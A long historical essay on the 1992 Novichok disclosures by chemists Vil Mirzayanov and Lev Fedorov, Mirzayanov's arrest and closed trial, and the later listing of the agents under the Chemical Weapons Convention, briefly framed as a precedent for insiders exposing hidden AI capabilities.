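# Vil Mirzayanov's 1992 Novichok disclosures as a precedent for insider reporting on hidden AI capabilities

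## The secret nerve-agent programme and what the two chemists published, up to October 1992

In September 1992 two Russian chemists, Vil Mirzayanov and Lev Fedorov, told the press that a Moscow institute had developed a new and exceptionally powerful nerve agent. They said Russia was still testing it while its diplomats helped to conclude a worldwide treaty banning chemical weapons. The agent belongs to a family now called Novichok, Russian for "newcomer", which Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The security ministry arrested Mirzayanov that October for revealing state secrets. The treaty's members did not add Novichok agents to its lists until more than 25 years later.

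The affair bears on whether an AI developer's employees can expose a dangerous capability that the developer hides and outsiders have no good way to detect. How far the comparison holds depends on what the two chemists knew and published, and on which rules Russia had accepted at the time.

### Nerve agents and the rules of 1992

Nerve agents are chemical relatives of some insecticides. They block an enzyme that ends the signal from a nerve to a muscle, so the muscles seize up and the victim stops breathing. The standard for comparison in 1992 was VX, a liquid that British chemists invented and the US Army refined in the 1950s. The Los Angeles Times article *Jailed Russian Chemist Is Free-Speech Hero* says that a pinhead-sized drop on the skin kills a grown man in 15 minutes.

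A binary weapon carries two components that mix to form the agent shortly before or during use. This usually makes the weapon safer to store and move. It also complicates arms control, because an inspector looking for the finished agent may find only its ingredients.

Few binding rules applied to any of this in 1992. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons but let states make and keep them. In April 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "the Soviet Union has stopped making chemical weapons", a statement Fedorov quoted in his study of the programme, *Chemical Weapons in Russia* (1994). The statement covered production but not research. On 1 June 1990 Gorbachev and President George Bush signed an agreement to stop production and destroy stocks. It was still unratified in the autumn of 1992, although Boris Yeltsin had announced in January that Russia would observe it.

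The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) would turn such promises into law, and it bans development as well as production, stockpiling and use. Negotiators in Geneva settled the lists of chemicals by the end of 1991 and finished the text in September 1992, after six or seven years of work, according to CISSM's *A History of Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons* (2019), a slide presentation from a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland. States could sign from January 1993, and the treaty entered into force in April 1997.

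Much of the later argument about Novichok comes from confusing two parts of this treaty, the schedules and the general purpose criterion. The schedules list chemicals that a member state must declare and open to routine inspection. Under the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical made or held for a banned purpose is a chemical weapon, whether or not a schedule lists it. So a state that invents an unlisted nerve agent for the battlefield escapes routine inspection but still breaks the ban. In practice, though, another government can invoke the criterion against an unlisted chemical only if it already knows or suspects that the chemical exists.

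### Foliant

The agents came from GosNIIOKhT, the state institute for organic chemistry and technology, and the programme was code-named Foliant. The institute occupied a concrete building on Moscow's Highway of the Enthusiasts, where the only sign outside was for a cancer clinic in a corner of the first floor.

The programme's dates are uncertain. Will Englund, then a Moscow correspondent of the Baltimore Sun, reported in October 1992 that breakthrough research began in 1982 and in 1987, the year of Gorbachev's statement, yielded a binary agent nicknamed Novichok No. 5. Lowry reprinted Englund's dispatches in *Novichuk* (2018). Fedorov dated the first work to 1973–1976 and listed a State Prize for Foliant in 1981, so by his account the programme was already under way in 1982.

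Fedorov also traced the programme's official authority to two joint decrees by the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers. The institute carried out the concluding cycle of research under the first, issued in March 1983. The second, on developing binary weapons, was issued in October 1989, two and a half years after Gorbachev had announced the end of production.

These decrees bear on who knew about the programme. In 1992 Fedorov told the Los Angeles Times he was convinced the generals had worked without Yeltsin's knowledge. Mirzayanov thought Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister in 1987, might not have been told. Both may be right about those individuals, but if Fedorov described the decrees correctly, some Soviet leaders must have known. By Mirzayanov's own account, Gorbachev handed out the Lenin Prizes for the new weapon.

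### The insider and the academic

Mirzayanov, who was 57, described his career in an interview with the magazine Novoye Vremya. A translation appears in the 14 November issue of JPRS's *Arms Control* (1992), a US government bulletin of translated press reports. He had worked at GosNIIOKhT for more than 25 years. The Baltimore Sun gave 13, perhaps confusing him with another of its sources, who had arrived 13 years earlier. He specialised in measuring minute concentrations of poisons in air, water and soil, and for his last five years he headed the department for countering foreign intelligence services.

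Although that title suggests catching spies, Mirzayanov insisted that the work was purely technical and that his department tracked airborne emissions and analysed outflows. After his release from jail he told Englund, in one of the dispatches that Lowry reprinted, that the job involved finding ways to hide the chemical traces of poison-gas tests. He therefore had to know what a foreign analyst could detect, and what they would miss, in a sample taken downwind or downstream of the institute. He knew about concealment from his own work, but on the national stockpile he mostly repeated colleagues, who had told him that the country held 60,000 to 70,000 tonnes of agents, against an official figure of 40,000.

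His motives came partly from years of disillusion. He and his colleagues had asked the military how, where and against whom it might use chemical weapons, and had never received an intelligible answer. They kept working, he said, out of inertia, for slightly better pay and because they knew no other trade. He came to believe that the work benefited only the "chemical generals", who got research budgets and prizes from it. One of them was Anatoly Kuntsevich, a former deputy head of the chemical troops. By Mirzayanov's account, Kuntsevich gave an assurance in 1987 that production had stopped, received a Lenin Prize for the new weapon in 1991 and then became Yeltsin's chief aide on chemical weapons, with responsibility for disarmament.

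Mirzayanov published his first article in October 1991, while he still worked at the institute, so a grudge over losing his job can't explain why he began. He left in early 1992. The Sun reported that he quit in January, but his wife told the Los Angeles Times that he was among the first to go when the institute cut staff in February.

Fedorov had worked at the Academy of Sciences since graduating in 1964. He had no access to secret material and had never helped develop or produce chemical weapons. He studied pollution, especially by dioxins. He also had a personal reason to look at the weapons plants, because he was a Chuvash and the largest of them was at Novocheboksarsk in Chuvashia.

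Mirzayanov had the knowledge and therefore the legal risk, while Fedorov could put awkward questions to officials in his own name. Fedorov asked the Foreign Ministry for the locations of the storage bases, but it refused, saying it had already told the Americans in confidence. He also asked to take soil samples at an old mustard-gas plant in Chapayevsk, and the head of the chemical troops personally refused. In an open letter after the arrest, he described his part as helping Mirzayanov "be heard beyond Mayakovskiy Square and the Lubyanka".

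Fedorov could not, however, serve as a second witness, so in September 1992 the secret part of the story depended on Mirzayanov alone. *Nezavisimaya Gazeta*, in a report translated in the 4 November issue of JPRS's *Arms Control* (1992), wrote that it was chiefly Mirzayanov who could have known such sensitive details. Fedorov told the paper that he knew of no use of secret documents and believed many of his colleagues already knew the facts in the article. That may have been a sensible thing to say during a secrets investigation.

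### From Kuranty to Novoye Vremya

Mirzayanov first went public alone, in the Moscow newspaper Kuranty on 10 October 1991. He disclosed that the institute's leaders had organised experimental industrial production of a new toxic substance. The security service took no visible action. His wife recalled no Western reaction, only attention from his superiors.

Mirzayanov made his second attempt with a co-author and a foreign newspaper. The two chemists spoke to Englund on 15 September 1992, and the Sun printed its first report the next day. They hoped that a story in the West would give them some protection, because Russia needed American aid. The Western experts Englund consulted were sceptical, "to put it mildly". The chemists' own article, "Poisoned Policy", appeared in the weekly Moscow News issue of 20 September. The issue may have gone on sale before that date, because Englund recalled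 in *What A Brave Russian Scientist Told Me About Novichok* (2018) that the men told him the article would come out the day after the interview.

Englund spent the next month finding more of the institute's scientists. His longer report of 18 October introduced the names Foliant and Novichok and described continuing research, including work on Novichok Nos. 8 and 9. It quoted Eduard Sarkisian, a toxicologist who still worked at the institute. Englund also interviewed Andrei Zheleznyakov, who never fully recovered from exposure to a tiny amount of the agent in a laboratory accident. With these sources, the disclosure no longer depended on Mirzayanov alone. Mirzayanov denied telling the Sun anything about Foliant.

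On 20 October the chemists gave their interview to Novoye Vremya. Security officers arrested Mirzayanov two days later, but the magazine still printed the interview, which is the source of most of the precise figures in the case. Summaries in the Los Angeles Times and in the Russian newspapers that JPRS translated show how much the September article had already contained.

| Subject | "Poisoned Policy" (Moscow News, September 1992) | Added in October 1992 |
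|---|---|---|
| Potency | "Significantly" more effective than VX and harder to treat | Mirzayanov: five to eight times superior to the most toxic VX-type agents |
| Quantity | An industrial batch, produced in spring 1991 | Mirzayanov: 5 to 10 tonnes, from a plant in Volgograd |
| Field tests | Early 1992, near Nukus in Uzbekistan, and not at the known site of Shikhany | Mirzayanov: trials ended in the spring, on the soil of a newly independent state whose president probably did not know |
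| Rewards | Lenin Prizes from Gorbachev in spring 1991 | Mirzayanov: such a prize follows only after an industrial batch |
| Code names | None in the summaries | The Sun: Foliant and Novichok |

The potency figure is uncertain. Mirzayanov applied "five to eight times" to the agent's "combat characteristics", which could include more than toxicity, and he cited no measurement. Englund later recalled hearing "10 times more powerful", but he was writing 26 years afterwards and put the arrest in the wrong year. Fedorov himself wrote in 1994 that no data on the new weapons' combat characteristics were available beyond their superiority to VX and their resistance to medical treatment.

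Mirzayanov gave an argument for the quantity produced as well as a number. When his interviewer, Oleg Vishnyakov, objected that the United States did similar laboratory research, Mirzayanov answered that a laboratory result would not have earned a Lenin Prize, and that field trials needed 5 to 10 tonnes. It is reasonable to infer from the prize that a batch was made, and a determined investigator might have been able to confirm the award, but the only evidence for the tonnage was Mirzayanov's word.

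The article's claim about the test site matters most for verification. The newspaper Trud quoted its explanation for avoiding Shikhany: "it has become too cumbersome to try to avoid the American satellites". Satellites are one of the "national technical means" a state uses to monitor another state's compliance. If the explanation is true, American surveillance made testing at Shikhany inconvenient enough that the testers went where they expected less of it. Mirzayanov's old post makes it plausible that he would know the reason for such a move, though none of the other scientists is on record as confirming it. Englund's later account names both Shikhany and the Nukus region as test sites, which is at least consistent with a move.

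In the Novoye Vremya interview, the chemists withheld the new agent's formula and the method of making it, which another weapons maker would most have wanted. As a result, foreign laboratories could not check the claim, and negotiators could not propose a particular chemical for the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules.

Security officers seized another article by the two men when it was ready for print at the weekly Argumenty i Fakty, but Nezavisimaya Gazeta published the text on 30 October. Most of it concerned old poisons that the army had buried, burned or dumped at sea. The two men also raised a central problem for the treaty, writing that the new agent was on none of the lists agreed in Geneva and that the negotiators had not agreed on methods of detecting it.

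### Whether Russia broke any rule

Officials initially denied the Sun's first report. On 18 September, an unnamed senior figure in the Defence Ministry called it an irresponsible fabrication and said that Russia had not violated even draft agreements on chemical weapons (JPRS, *Arms Control*, 8 October 1992).

After the arrest, the government relied more on a fairly good legal argument. Kuntsevich told the army newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda that no existing international agreement banned research and testing, and he told Englund, "We played the game under the agreed-upon rules." A. Gorbovskiy, an official on Kuntsevich's committee, went further and said that no agreement prohibited development or production. Nikolai Pyatkov of the Foreign Ministry pointed out to the Los Angeles Times that nobody had yet signed the Geneva draft.

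Kuntsevich also said the future convention would allow such work. Any laboratory could make up to 100 grams of highly active compounds a year, he said, and a state could make up to a tonne a year at a special small facility, under international supervision, to develop defences and train troops. If Mirzayanov was right, the Soviet work would not have met these conditions, because a batch of 5 to 10 tonnes is at least five times a state's yearly limit and no international body supervised it.

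The charge of continued production was harder to answer than the charge of research. Mirzayanov said that the Soviet Union kept making an older type of nerve agent for at least two years after the 1987 announcement. Moscow News dated the industrial batch of the new agent to spring 1991, after Gorbachev had signed the agreement with Bush to stop production. If both accounts are right, the Soviet government broke its word twice. But the first promise was only a public statement, and the second was part of an unratified agreement. Under international law, a state that has signed a treaty is expected not to defeat its purpose before ratification, and a lawyer might have argued a case on that basis. The agreement did not cover development, as Vishnyakov noted, so the case would have depended on the batch, for which there was little public evidence.

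Fedorov also conceded that "technically we are not violating the convention", but for a different reason. He told Novoye Vremya that the two components of the binary weapon were not on the draft convention's list of substances subject to inspection. He still thought the conduct dishonourable and wanted the disarmament talks to start again. He was right that Russia was not in breach of the CWC, but his reasoning was wrong. Russia was not in breach because the CWC did not yet bind anyone. Once the treaty applied, the components' absence from the list would have spared Russia routine inspection, but the general purpose criterion would still have made the weapon illegal.

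Waller wrote in *The chemical weapons coverup* that the Moscow News article described "the specific intent to circumvent the CWC". The chronology only partly supports such intent. Fedorov dates the first agents to the mid-1970s, about a decade before the negotiations that produced the treaty text, so their inventors can hardly have designed them around its lists. The binary work under the 1989 decree did overlap with the talks, and a wish to stay off the lists may have shaped it, but neither chemist published a document proving this.

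The Soviet Union ratified the treaty banning biological weapons in 1975, and in September 1992 the Russian government admitted, in a joint statement with the United States and Britain, that violations had continued until March of that year. The nerve-agent programme, by contrast, was under no binding ban in 1992, and the government had not admitted to it. Mirzayanov and Fedorov had exposed a hidden capability, meaning one that its developer has but conceals from the public, regulators or treaty partners, whether or not having it is illegal.

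Concealment did its damage by delaying information about the Novichok agents until it was too late to list them. Negotiators had settled the lists by the end of 1991. CISSM dates the first information on the agents to October 1992, and even the Sun's report came out only on 16 September that year. Mirzayanov's Kuranty article of 10 October 1991 may have come in time, but it gave no chemical name to put on a list.

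## Arrest, secret charges and the collapse of the case, 1992 to 1994

The security service had taken no action over Mirzayanov's Kuranty article in October 1991. In 1992 a deputy director of GosNIIOKhT wrote to the Security Ministry, the KGB's successor, asking it to "decide the question of bringing criminal charges" against him. The Moscow Times' *Landmark Court Case Won by Mirzayanov* describes the lawsuit he later brought, in which the letter came to light. The arrest order dates from 20 October 1992, two days after the Baltimore Sun printed the names Foliant and Novichok. Nezavisimaya Gazeta attributed the order to the Sun's report, while Mirzayanov's wife blamed the Moscow News article, which had named General Kuntsevich. The timing favours Nezavisimaya Gazeta's explanation, because the Moscow News article had already been out for a month.

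### The arrest and the first release

Security officers went to both chemists' flats on the morning of 22 October. Fedorov told the newspaper Kommersant, in a report that JPRS translated, that Mirzayanov kept the officers out for an hour while he telephoned acquaintances, until they took the door off its hinges. But Mirzayanov's wife told the Los Angeles Times that she came home to find about 15 men hammering on the door, and that he opened it when she called to him. The telephone calls may have helped him, since Kommersant printed the story the next morning.

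The officers took Mirzayanov to Lefortovo prison. According to Fedorov, they searched the flat in Mirzayanov's absence. Kommersant heard that they had found secret documents there, but Fedorov said this could not be true. The officers held Fedorov for half a day as a witness. They also detained a scientist named Sarkisyan, presumably the toxicologist whom the Sun had quoted, and released him that evening on condition that he stay in town.

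Other officers visited the newspapers. They took the original of "Poisoned Policy" from Moscow News and the chemists' unpublished article from Argumenty i Fakty. They questioned Oleg Vishnyakov of Novoye Vremya and went home with him to confiscate the tapes of his interview. The next day they also demanded the text, said checking it for secrets would take at least a week, and advised the magazine to delay publication.

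Investigators had about ten days to charge Mirzayanov or let him go. On 30 October they charged him under Article 75 of the criminal code, which covered the disclosure of state secrets. The ministry's press office gave the penalty as two to five years, while Novoye Vremya and several later reports gave a maximum of eight. The Iofe Center's *Mirzayanov Vil Sultanovich*, an archive entry, specifies part 1 of Article 75, so the higher figure may belong to another part.

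Mirzayanov's wife had hired a lawyer, Aleksandr Asnis. The ministry refused to let Asnis see his client or read the file, because he had no clearance for top-secret documents, and offered Mirzayanov a lawyer of its own choosing. Investigators therefore questioned Mirzayanov without Asnis, and he said after his release that this had disturbed him most.

Mirzayanov complained to a court, and on 3 November the Kalininskiy district court in Moscow freed him on a written pledge not to leave town. Waller, in *Post-Soviet Sakharovs*, credits a group of reform-minded leaders in the Supreme Soviet, Russia's parliament, for his release. The day before, the prosecutor general and the ecology minister had both spoken to parliament about the case, and the minister complained that he had to learn from the newspapers what was going on in the capital.

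### A secret list of secrets

Article 75 made it a crime to reveal a state secret but did not define the term. Boris Kuznetsov, a lawyer who had defended others against the same charge, pointed out that the article on theft did define theft.

The definition was in a list that was itself secret. According to Novoye Vremya, the Soviet Council of Ministers had issued the list in the early 1980s, a constitutional committee had abolished it in 1989, and parliament had not yet passed a law to replace it. The magazine called the state inspectorate responsible for keeping secrets out of the press. An official there said the inspectorate had nobody who could assess a secret, and the employee who might have had a copy of the list had left.

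The investigators held that Soviet rules still applied, though reports disagree about which ones. The Los Angeles Times cited a decree of 14 January 1992 in which Yeltsin kept the Soviet standards in force. Kommersant described a 1971 list that Yeltsin had reissued in the spring. Leonid Syukasev, the prosecutor overseeing the investigation, told Izvestiya it was "beyond argument" that the facts Mirzayanov had published were on the government's list, but he would not say which facts. Izvestiya heard unofficially that the offence was naming the site of the secret work.

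On 30 March 1993, five months after the arrest, Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed an order adding information about chemical weapons to the list. Mirzayanov obtained the order, which was marked "Top Secret", while preparing his defence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Whistle-Blower Calls Closed Trial ‘a Crime’* (1994). If Syukasev was right, the order was unnecessary, though Chernomyrdin may only have been making the older list explicit, since it already covered the development of new types of weapons in general. The prosecution included the order in its evidence, which allowed the defence to argue that the state was punishing Mirzayanov under a rule it had written after the event.

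Russia's constitution of December 1993 made this objection much stronger. It barred prosecution under unpublished laws and for acts that were not offences when committed. The environmental group Bellona later used both provisions to defend Aleksandr Nikitin, who was also accused of disclosing state secrets. Bellona reported that the Prosecutor General's office had agreed with its reading of them.

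### The state's case and the necessity defence

The prosecutors' argument was reasonable but limited. Yu. Demin, the Security Ministry's head of legal affairs, said that Mirzayanov was a "secret bearer" and not a journalist, so talk of a new censorship was misplaced. Syukasev added that Article 75 applied only to people who received information through their work and had voluntarily promised to keep it secret. Fedorov had signed no such promise, so he was only a witness.

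Mirzayanov said he had given no written promise to keep his research secret, and Fedorov said Mirzayanov had signed nothing when he left the institute. Mirzayanov's wife, however, told the Los Angeles Times that he had signed an oath of silence when he started there. Her account is easier to believe, because it did not help him and because a secret weapons institute was unlikely to employ him without such an oath.

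The fullest statement of the alleged harm is a letter of 29 April 1993 from General Mikhail Kolesnikov, chief of the General Staff, to the ministry's head of investigations. The investigative outlet Proekt obtained a copy and quoted it in *The Secret Folio* (2018). Kolesnikov wrote that Mirzayanov had damaged the country's defences by disclosing the results of "our chemical weapons research and development". He also complained that the publications gave details that Russia would not provide to other countries in its future treaty declarations. This may mean only that the declarations did not require research results, but it is also consistent with Mirzayanov's warning that the military intended to omit the new agents.

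Izvestiya proposed a defence based on Article 14 of the criminal code. Under that article, an otherwise criminal act was not a crime if the person acted to remove a danger to the state, the public or an individual, if no other means could remove it, and if the act did less harm than it prevented. The newspaper asked whether it was humane to prosecute a man who was warning everyone, including his bosses, of mortal danger.

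The condition about other means would have been the hardest to satisfy. Waller writes that the scientists first tried to work quietly through the system, and that they were not free to go over their superiors' heads to elected leaders. Mirzayanov could have added that Yeltsin's chief adviser on chemical weapons was Kuntsevich, one of the men he was accusing. A prosecutor might have replied that he could have gone privately to a sympathetic member of parliament. The comparison of harms was more favourable to him because he had withheld the formula, but no court ruled on either condition.

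### The closed trial

The investigation lasted 15 months. In April 1993 the ministry summoned Englund to Lefortovo. Englund recalled in an article published in The New Zealand Herald that his interrogator typed up questions he had not asked and answers Englund had not given. Englund refused to sign the record, and his interpreter, Andrei Mironov, a former political prisoner, signed it in his place.

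The trial opened behind closed doors on 6 January 1994 and adjourned after half an hour because Mirzayanov's lawyer and a judge were ill. The Christian Science Monitor's *Trial of Scientist Raises Doubts About Russian Freedoms* reports that the US State Department had asked several times for international observers to attend. When the trial resumed on 24 January, the three judges rejected every defence motion. According to Mirzayanov, the prosecutor told them that Yeltsin had said Russia had the same secrets as the Soviet Union.

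Mirzayanov refused to return to a trial he considered unconstitutional, and the authorities arrested him again on 27 January. *Secret trial of Russian scientist* (Clarke, 1994) reports that they first put him in a 15-square-metre cell with about 50 other prisoners, and moved him to better conditions as attention to the case grew. On the evening of 22 February, the prison warden gave him 50 roubles for the metro and told him to go home, according to *Whistle-blower emerges from jail in Moscow* (Higgins, 1994). By then the case had gone back to the prosecutor for further investigation.

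Acting Prosecutor General Aleksei Ilyushenko closed the case on 11 March 1994. According to the Iofe Center, he did so for lack of a *corpus delicti*, meaning that Mirzayanov's actions did not amount to a crime. *Russia's Secret Nerve Gas* (Moynihan 1994), a speech given to the US Senate four days later, confirms the date. Later newspaper reports say the state dropped the charges in February, probably because reporters confused this decision with Mirzayanov's release from jail.

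Mirzayanov then sued, and in June 1994 a Moscow district court ordered the Public Prosecutor's Office to pay him 20 million roubles and the institute to pay 10 million, about $15,500 in all. He was apparently the first Russian citizen to successfully sue that office for violating civil or political rights. The Moscow Times' *Court Overturns Award for Mirzayanov* reports that a month later the city court overturned the award and sent the suit back to the lower court, partly because the law did not provide compensation for emotional harm.

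### How the prosecution confirmed the disclosure

The charge against Mirzayanov contradicted the Defence Ministry's earlier denial, because a made-up weapon cannot be a state secret. To convict him, prosecutors had to show that what he wrote was both true and secret. Russian journalists saw this at once, and the newspaper Trud asked whether the arrest meant that the scientist had told the truth. Joshua Lederberg, president of the New York Academy of Sciences, urged the government to drop the case, saying that otherwise "we must conclude that Mirzayanov was telling the truth".

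The arrest alone was weak evidence that Mirzayanov's claims were true. His wife said that employees of the institute broke the rules just by saying where they worked, so the state could have prosecuted him for that even if the rest of his story was false. The case documents were stronger evidence. Three scientists who assessed the disclosure for the security service reportedly found that Novichok and related agents existed, and concluded that he had committed treason. In his letter, Kolesnikov also treated the publications as an account of real research.

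Mirzayanov's defenders answered that the article contained no formula. The journalist Yevgenia Albats went further, arguing that it revealed no new substance or test site and that the real secret was that the generals had lied. She seems to be wrong about the test site, because the article placed the trials near Nukus. Under Article 75, a place name might have been enough to convict him even without a formula.

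The case showed that Russia had a secret programme and new agents, but it did not settle whether Russia had a working binary weapon or how much of the agents it had made. Fedorov, Mirzayanov's co-author, later described the claim about binary weapons as a natural assumption that only the military chemists could confirm, and he believed they had done so by prosecuting Mirzayanov. But Vladimir Uglev, one of the agents' main developers, told Proekt that work on a binary version of the new agent had failed and that the generals had deceived the Soviet leadership about it. He put the total output of the new agents at about 200 kilograms, while Mirzayanov had said it was up to 10 tonnes.

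### Why he went free

The writer David Wise, whose New York Times article Moynihan placed in the Congressional Record, attributed the outcome largely to Western pressure. Two campaigners, Gale Colby and Irene Goldman, worked for Mirzayanov's release, as did scientific and human rights organisations. The American ambassador, Thomas Pickering, publicly questioned how Russia could prosecute someone "for telling the truth" about an activity contrary to a treaty obligation. The United States was also helping to pay for Russia's chemical disarmament, which gave its complaints some force.

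Yet the pressure worked slowly. The United States protested again just before President Clinton's visit to Moscow in January 1994, but Mirzayanov was back in jail about two weeks after Clinton arrived. Support within Russia had also weakened. The pro-Yeltsin bloc Russia's Choice asked only that the court finish quickly and follow the law, and Yeltsin kept silent.

The unusual openness of those years probably mattered as much. Mirzayanov could appeal to a district court, give interviews while he awaited trial and rely on newspapers to print what the security officers had tried to suppress. By 1994 he could also cite a constitution that prohibited secret laws. Englund believed that officials were looking for an excuse to back down, and that Mironov provided one by declaring the record of Englund's interrogation inaccurate. Ilyushenko's order gave a broader legal reason, and foreign pressure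 may have made him more willing to accept it.

Mirzayanov still spent about 40 days in jail, and after losing his job he supported his wife and two children on small grants from human rights organisations.

Andrei Zheleznyakov was one of two other insiders who spoke out with less protection. He was poisoned in 1987, when, according to Waller, the institute was rushing its tests to compete for that year's Lenin Prize. The KGB told his doctors that he had eaten a bad sausage and made them sign a confidentiality pledge. He received a disability pension on condition that he stay silent, but he spoke out in late 1992 to support Mirzayanov and Fedorov. He died in July 1993.

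Uglev came forward in early 1993, after Russia had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. Using his immunity from prosecution as an elected local councillor, he described in Novoye Vremya fifteen years of weapons work. According to Waller, he lost his job and the Security Ministry opened an investigation. He expected a trial because there had been so little outcry abroad. He kept speaking publicly for decades and advised journalists investigating later poisonings. On 3 November 2026, Meduza's *Vladimir Uglev, one of the developers of the Novichok nerve agent, dies* (2026) reported his death at the age of 80.

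Uglev said he had helped to make the agent, so unlike Fedorov he could confirm the secret part of Mirzayanov's story from his own work. He also went further than Mirzayanov when, as Clarke reports, he threatened in early 1994 to publish the formula unless the authorities stopped what he considered the unsafe destruction of chemical weapons near Shikhany.

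## What the disclosure changed in chemical arms control, 1993 to 2026

Russia signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, while its security ministry was still investigating Mirzayanov. The treaty entered into force in April 1997 with the lists of chemicals that negotiators had settled in 1991, and those lists did not change until June 2020. Kelle writes in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the agents reached the agenda of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, only after a poisoning in England in 2018. Kelle was a senior policy officer at the OPCW at the time.

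### What an unlisted agent escaped

From the day it took effect, the convention's general purpose criterion required any member that held Novichok agents as weapons to declare and destroy them. Mirzayanov told the Latvian broadcaster LSM that the Soviet army had adopted two of the agents just before the 1990 agreement with the United States, and that Russia still stored them after signing the convention. If those stocks still existed in 1997, Russia violated the convention by not declaring them. But Mirzayanov had left the institute in early 1992, so he can't have known about the later storage from his own work.

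Listing the agents would have given outsiders a routine way to notice such a breach. Schedule 1 is the strictest of the treaty's lists. A state that makes a Schedule 1 chemical, even a small amount for defensive research, must describe the facility to the OPCW, report its planned production each year and admit inspectors. McLeish describes in *Use of novichok agents* how these duties came to apply to Novichok agents in 2020. Before then, a laboratory could work on many of them without reporting anything, though Kelle points out that a broad entry in Schedule 2, which has looser rules, already covered some of them.

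Inspectors identify a sample by comparing it with a reference database. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2013) warned that a database limited to listed chemicals might prevent them from detecting other potential weapons.

Under the treaty, a member that has suspicions about unlisted chemicals in another member's territory can demand a challenge inspection, in which the OPCW inspects a site there at short notice. Mirzayanov's account named an institute in Moscow and a plant in Volgograd, which would have given a government somewhere to start. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first twelve years. Governments feared that inspectors would expose unrelated secrets, and that the OPCW would suffer if the inspectors found no proof.

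### What Western governments knew

Several Western governments may have known far more than Mirzayanov had published. In 2018 a group of German newspapers and broadcasters reported that the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, had recruited a Russian scientist as an informant in the early 1990s. According to DW, he offered information and a sample of the new agent in exchange for asylum for himself and his family. German officials disagreed about the offer, and some worried that accepting it would suggest Germany wanted its own chemical weapons. Chancellor Helmut Kohl and the defence ministry eventually let a sample go to a Swedish laboratory, which gave the BND the formula but not the sample.

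The Local reports that Kohl had the BND share the information with Germany's closest allies, including the American and British secret services. Some NATO countries then made small quantities of the agent to test protective gear and look for antidotes. The allies kept quiet in public to avoid damaging relations with Yeltsin. All of this comes from unidentified participants in the operation, and the BND refused to comment, Fox News reported.

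Firmer evidence of official silence dates from 2009. Mirzayanov's memoir, *State Secrets* (2008), had included chemical structures for the agents. On 3 April 2009 the US State Department sent confidential instructions to its delegation at a London meeting of the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The leaked cable, *Australia Group* (2009), told delegates not to start or join any substantive conversation about the book and to report anyone who raised it. They were to "express a lack of familiarity with the issue" and suggest that it was "best left to experts in capitals".

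The same cable encouraged other countries to use a review of the group's control lists to raise any problems they had encountered. The ingredients of Novichok agents were an obvious subject for such a review, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Controlling Novichok Nerve Agents after the Skripal and Navalny Incidents* (2022) reports that the group controlled none of them as Novichok ingredients until after 2018, and then only some.

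The OPCW's scientific advisers considered Novichoks in 2011. In their report for the treaty's 2013 review conference, they said they had "insufficient information to comment on the existence or properties" of the agents. They recommended no change to the schedules and stressed that the treaty's definition of toxic chemicals already covered anything that might serve as a weapon. According to Kelle, the published literature did not settle the matter because the structures differed from one publication to another and nobody could independently confirm that any of them was the Soviet agent.

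If the German reports are right, several OPCW members could have resolved that uncertainty, because the BND's informant had given them the formula that Mirzayanov withheld in 1992. They apparently did not pass it to the advisers.

### The dispute over the 2008 book

When Mirzayanov printed structures, he gave up the restraint that he and Fedorov had shown in 1992. The case against him is that a hostile government or a terrorist group could learn from a structure what to aim for, even without a method of production. While the published structures conflicted, a would-be weapons maker could not tell which to trust, but a government that discussed one of them seriously would have given a hint. Adding an agent to the schedules also gives a hint, because the schedules are public. Avoiding such hints is probably the best justification for the American instructions, although the cable does not give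 any reason for them.

Silence could not keep the agents from Russia, which already had them. It did keep information from doctors, OPCW inspectors and the many governments that were not close allies of Germany. It also meant that Russia did not have to answer questions from other OPCW members. Silence may have suited NATO countries too, since any that made the agents for defensive tests did not have to declare them as Schedule 1 production while they were unlisted. The argument for silence was much stronger before Mirzayanov's book came out in 2008, because the public did not yet have the formula. After that, silence withheld only the confirmation that the formula was right.

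The book also made it harder to assign blame. In March 2018 Mirzayanov told reporters he was convinced that Russia had carried out the attack in England, because only Russians had developed these agents. But he conceded that the only other possibility was that someone had used the formulas in his book (Daily Sabah, 2018).

A murder in 1995, 13 years before Mirzayanov's book published the structures, suggests that the poison could spread without the book. Someone put a nerve agent on the office telephone of Ivan Kivelidi, a Russian banker, killing him and a second person. The Insider's *Ex-riot police officer tied to first Novichok murder case in 1995* (2026) reports that Leonid Rink, a chemist who had worked on the Novichok agents, told Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) that he had sold an ampoule of a similar substance to a former riot policeman that spring. The buyer confirmed this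 in court and said he had resold it to a member of the bank's board.

### Salisbury

On 4 March 2018 the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia collapsed in Salisbury, in southern England, after exposure to a Novichok nerve agent. Both survived. On 30 June the same nerve agent fatally poisoned Dawn Sturgess in nearby Amesbury.

Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, either by design or because it had lost control of its materials. It also accused Russia of failing for many years to declare weapons development programmes dating from the 1970s. Mirzayanov had warned of something similar in 1992.

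Russia rejected the accusations and denied that a Novichok programme had ever existed. Its ambassador to the United Nations suggested that Britain might have staged the poisoning to tarnish Russia. Good Morning America noted that the denials conflicted with Mirzayanov's account and a new interview with Rink. They also conflicted with Russia's prosecution of Mirzayanov for revealing the programme as a state secret. Russia also challenged the OPCW's investigative procedures, but the disarmament blog The Trench points out that Russia had approved them.

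In December 2019 a British coroner decided not to examine whether Russian officials beyond the two suspects were responsible for Sturgess's death. Her family challenged the decision and the High Court quashed it in 2020, McLeish reports. A public inquiry followed. The British authorities concluded that Vladimir Putin had probably sanctioned the attack, according to Particle.news' *Novichok Whistleblower Warns Russia Is Developing Harder-to-Detect Chemical Agents*, and Russia continues to deny it.

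### The two decisions of November 2019

The Salisbury attack gave the OPCW physical samples, which Mirzayanov's publications could not provide. Laboratories designated by the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. In April 2018, Guatemala raised the possibility of changing the schedules. Later that month, Russia asked the OPCW's director-general to draft a change, though only a member state could formally propose one.

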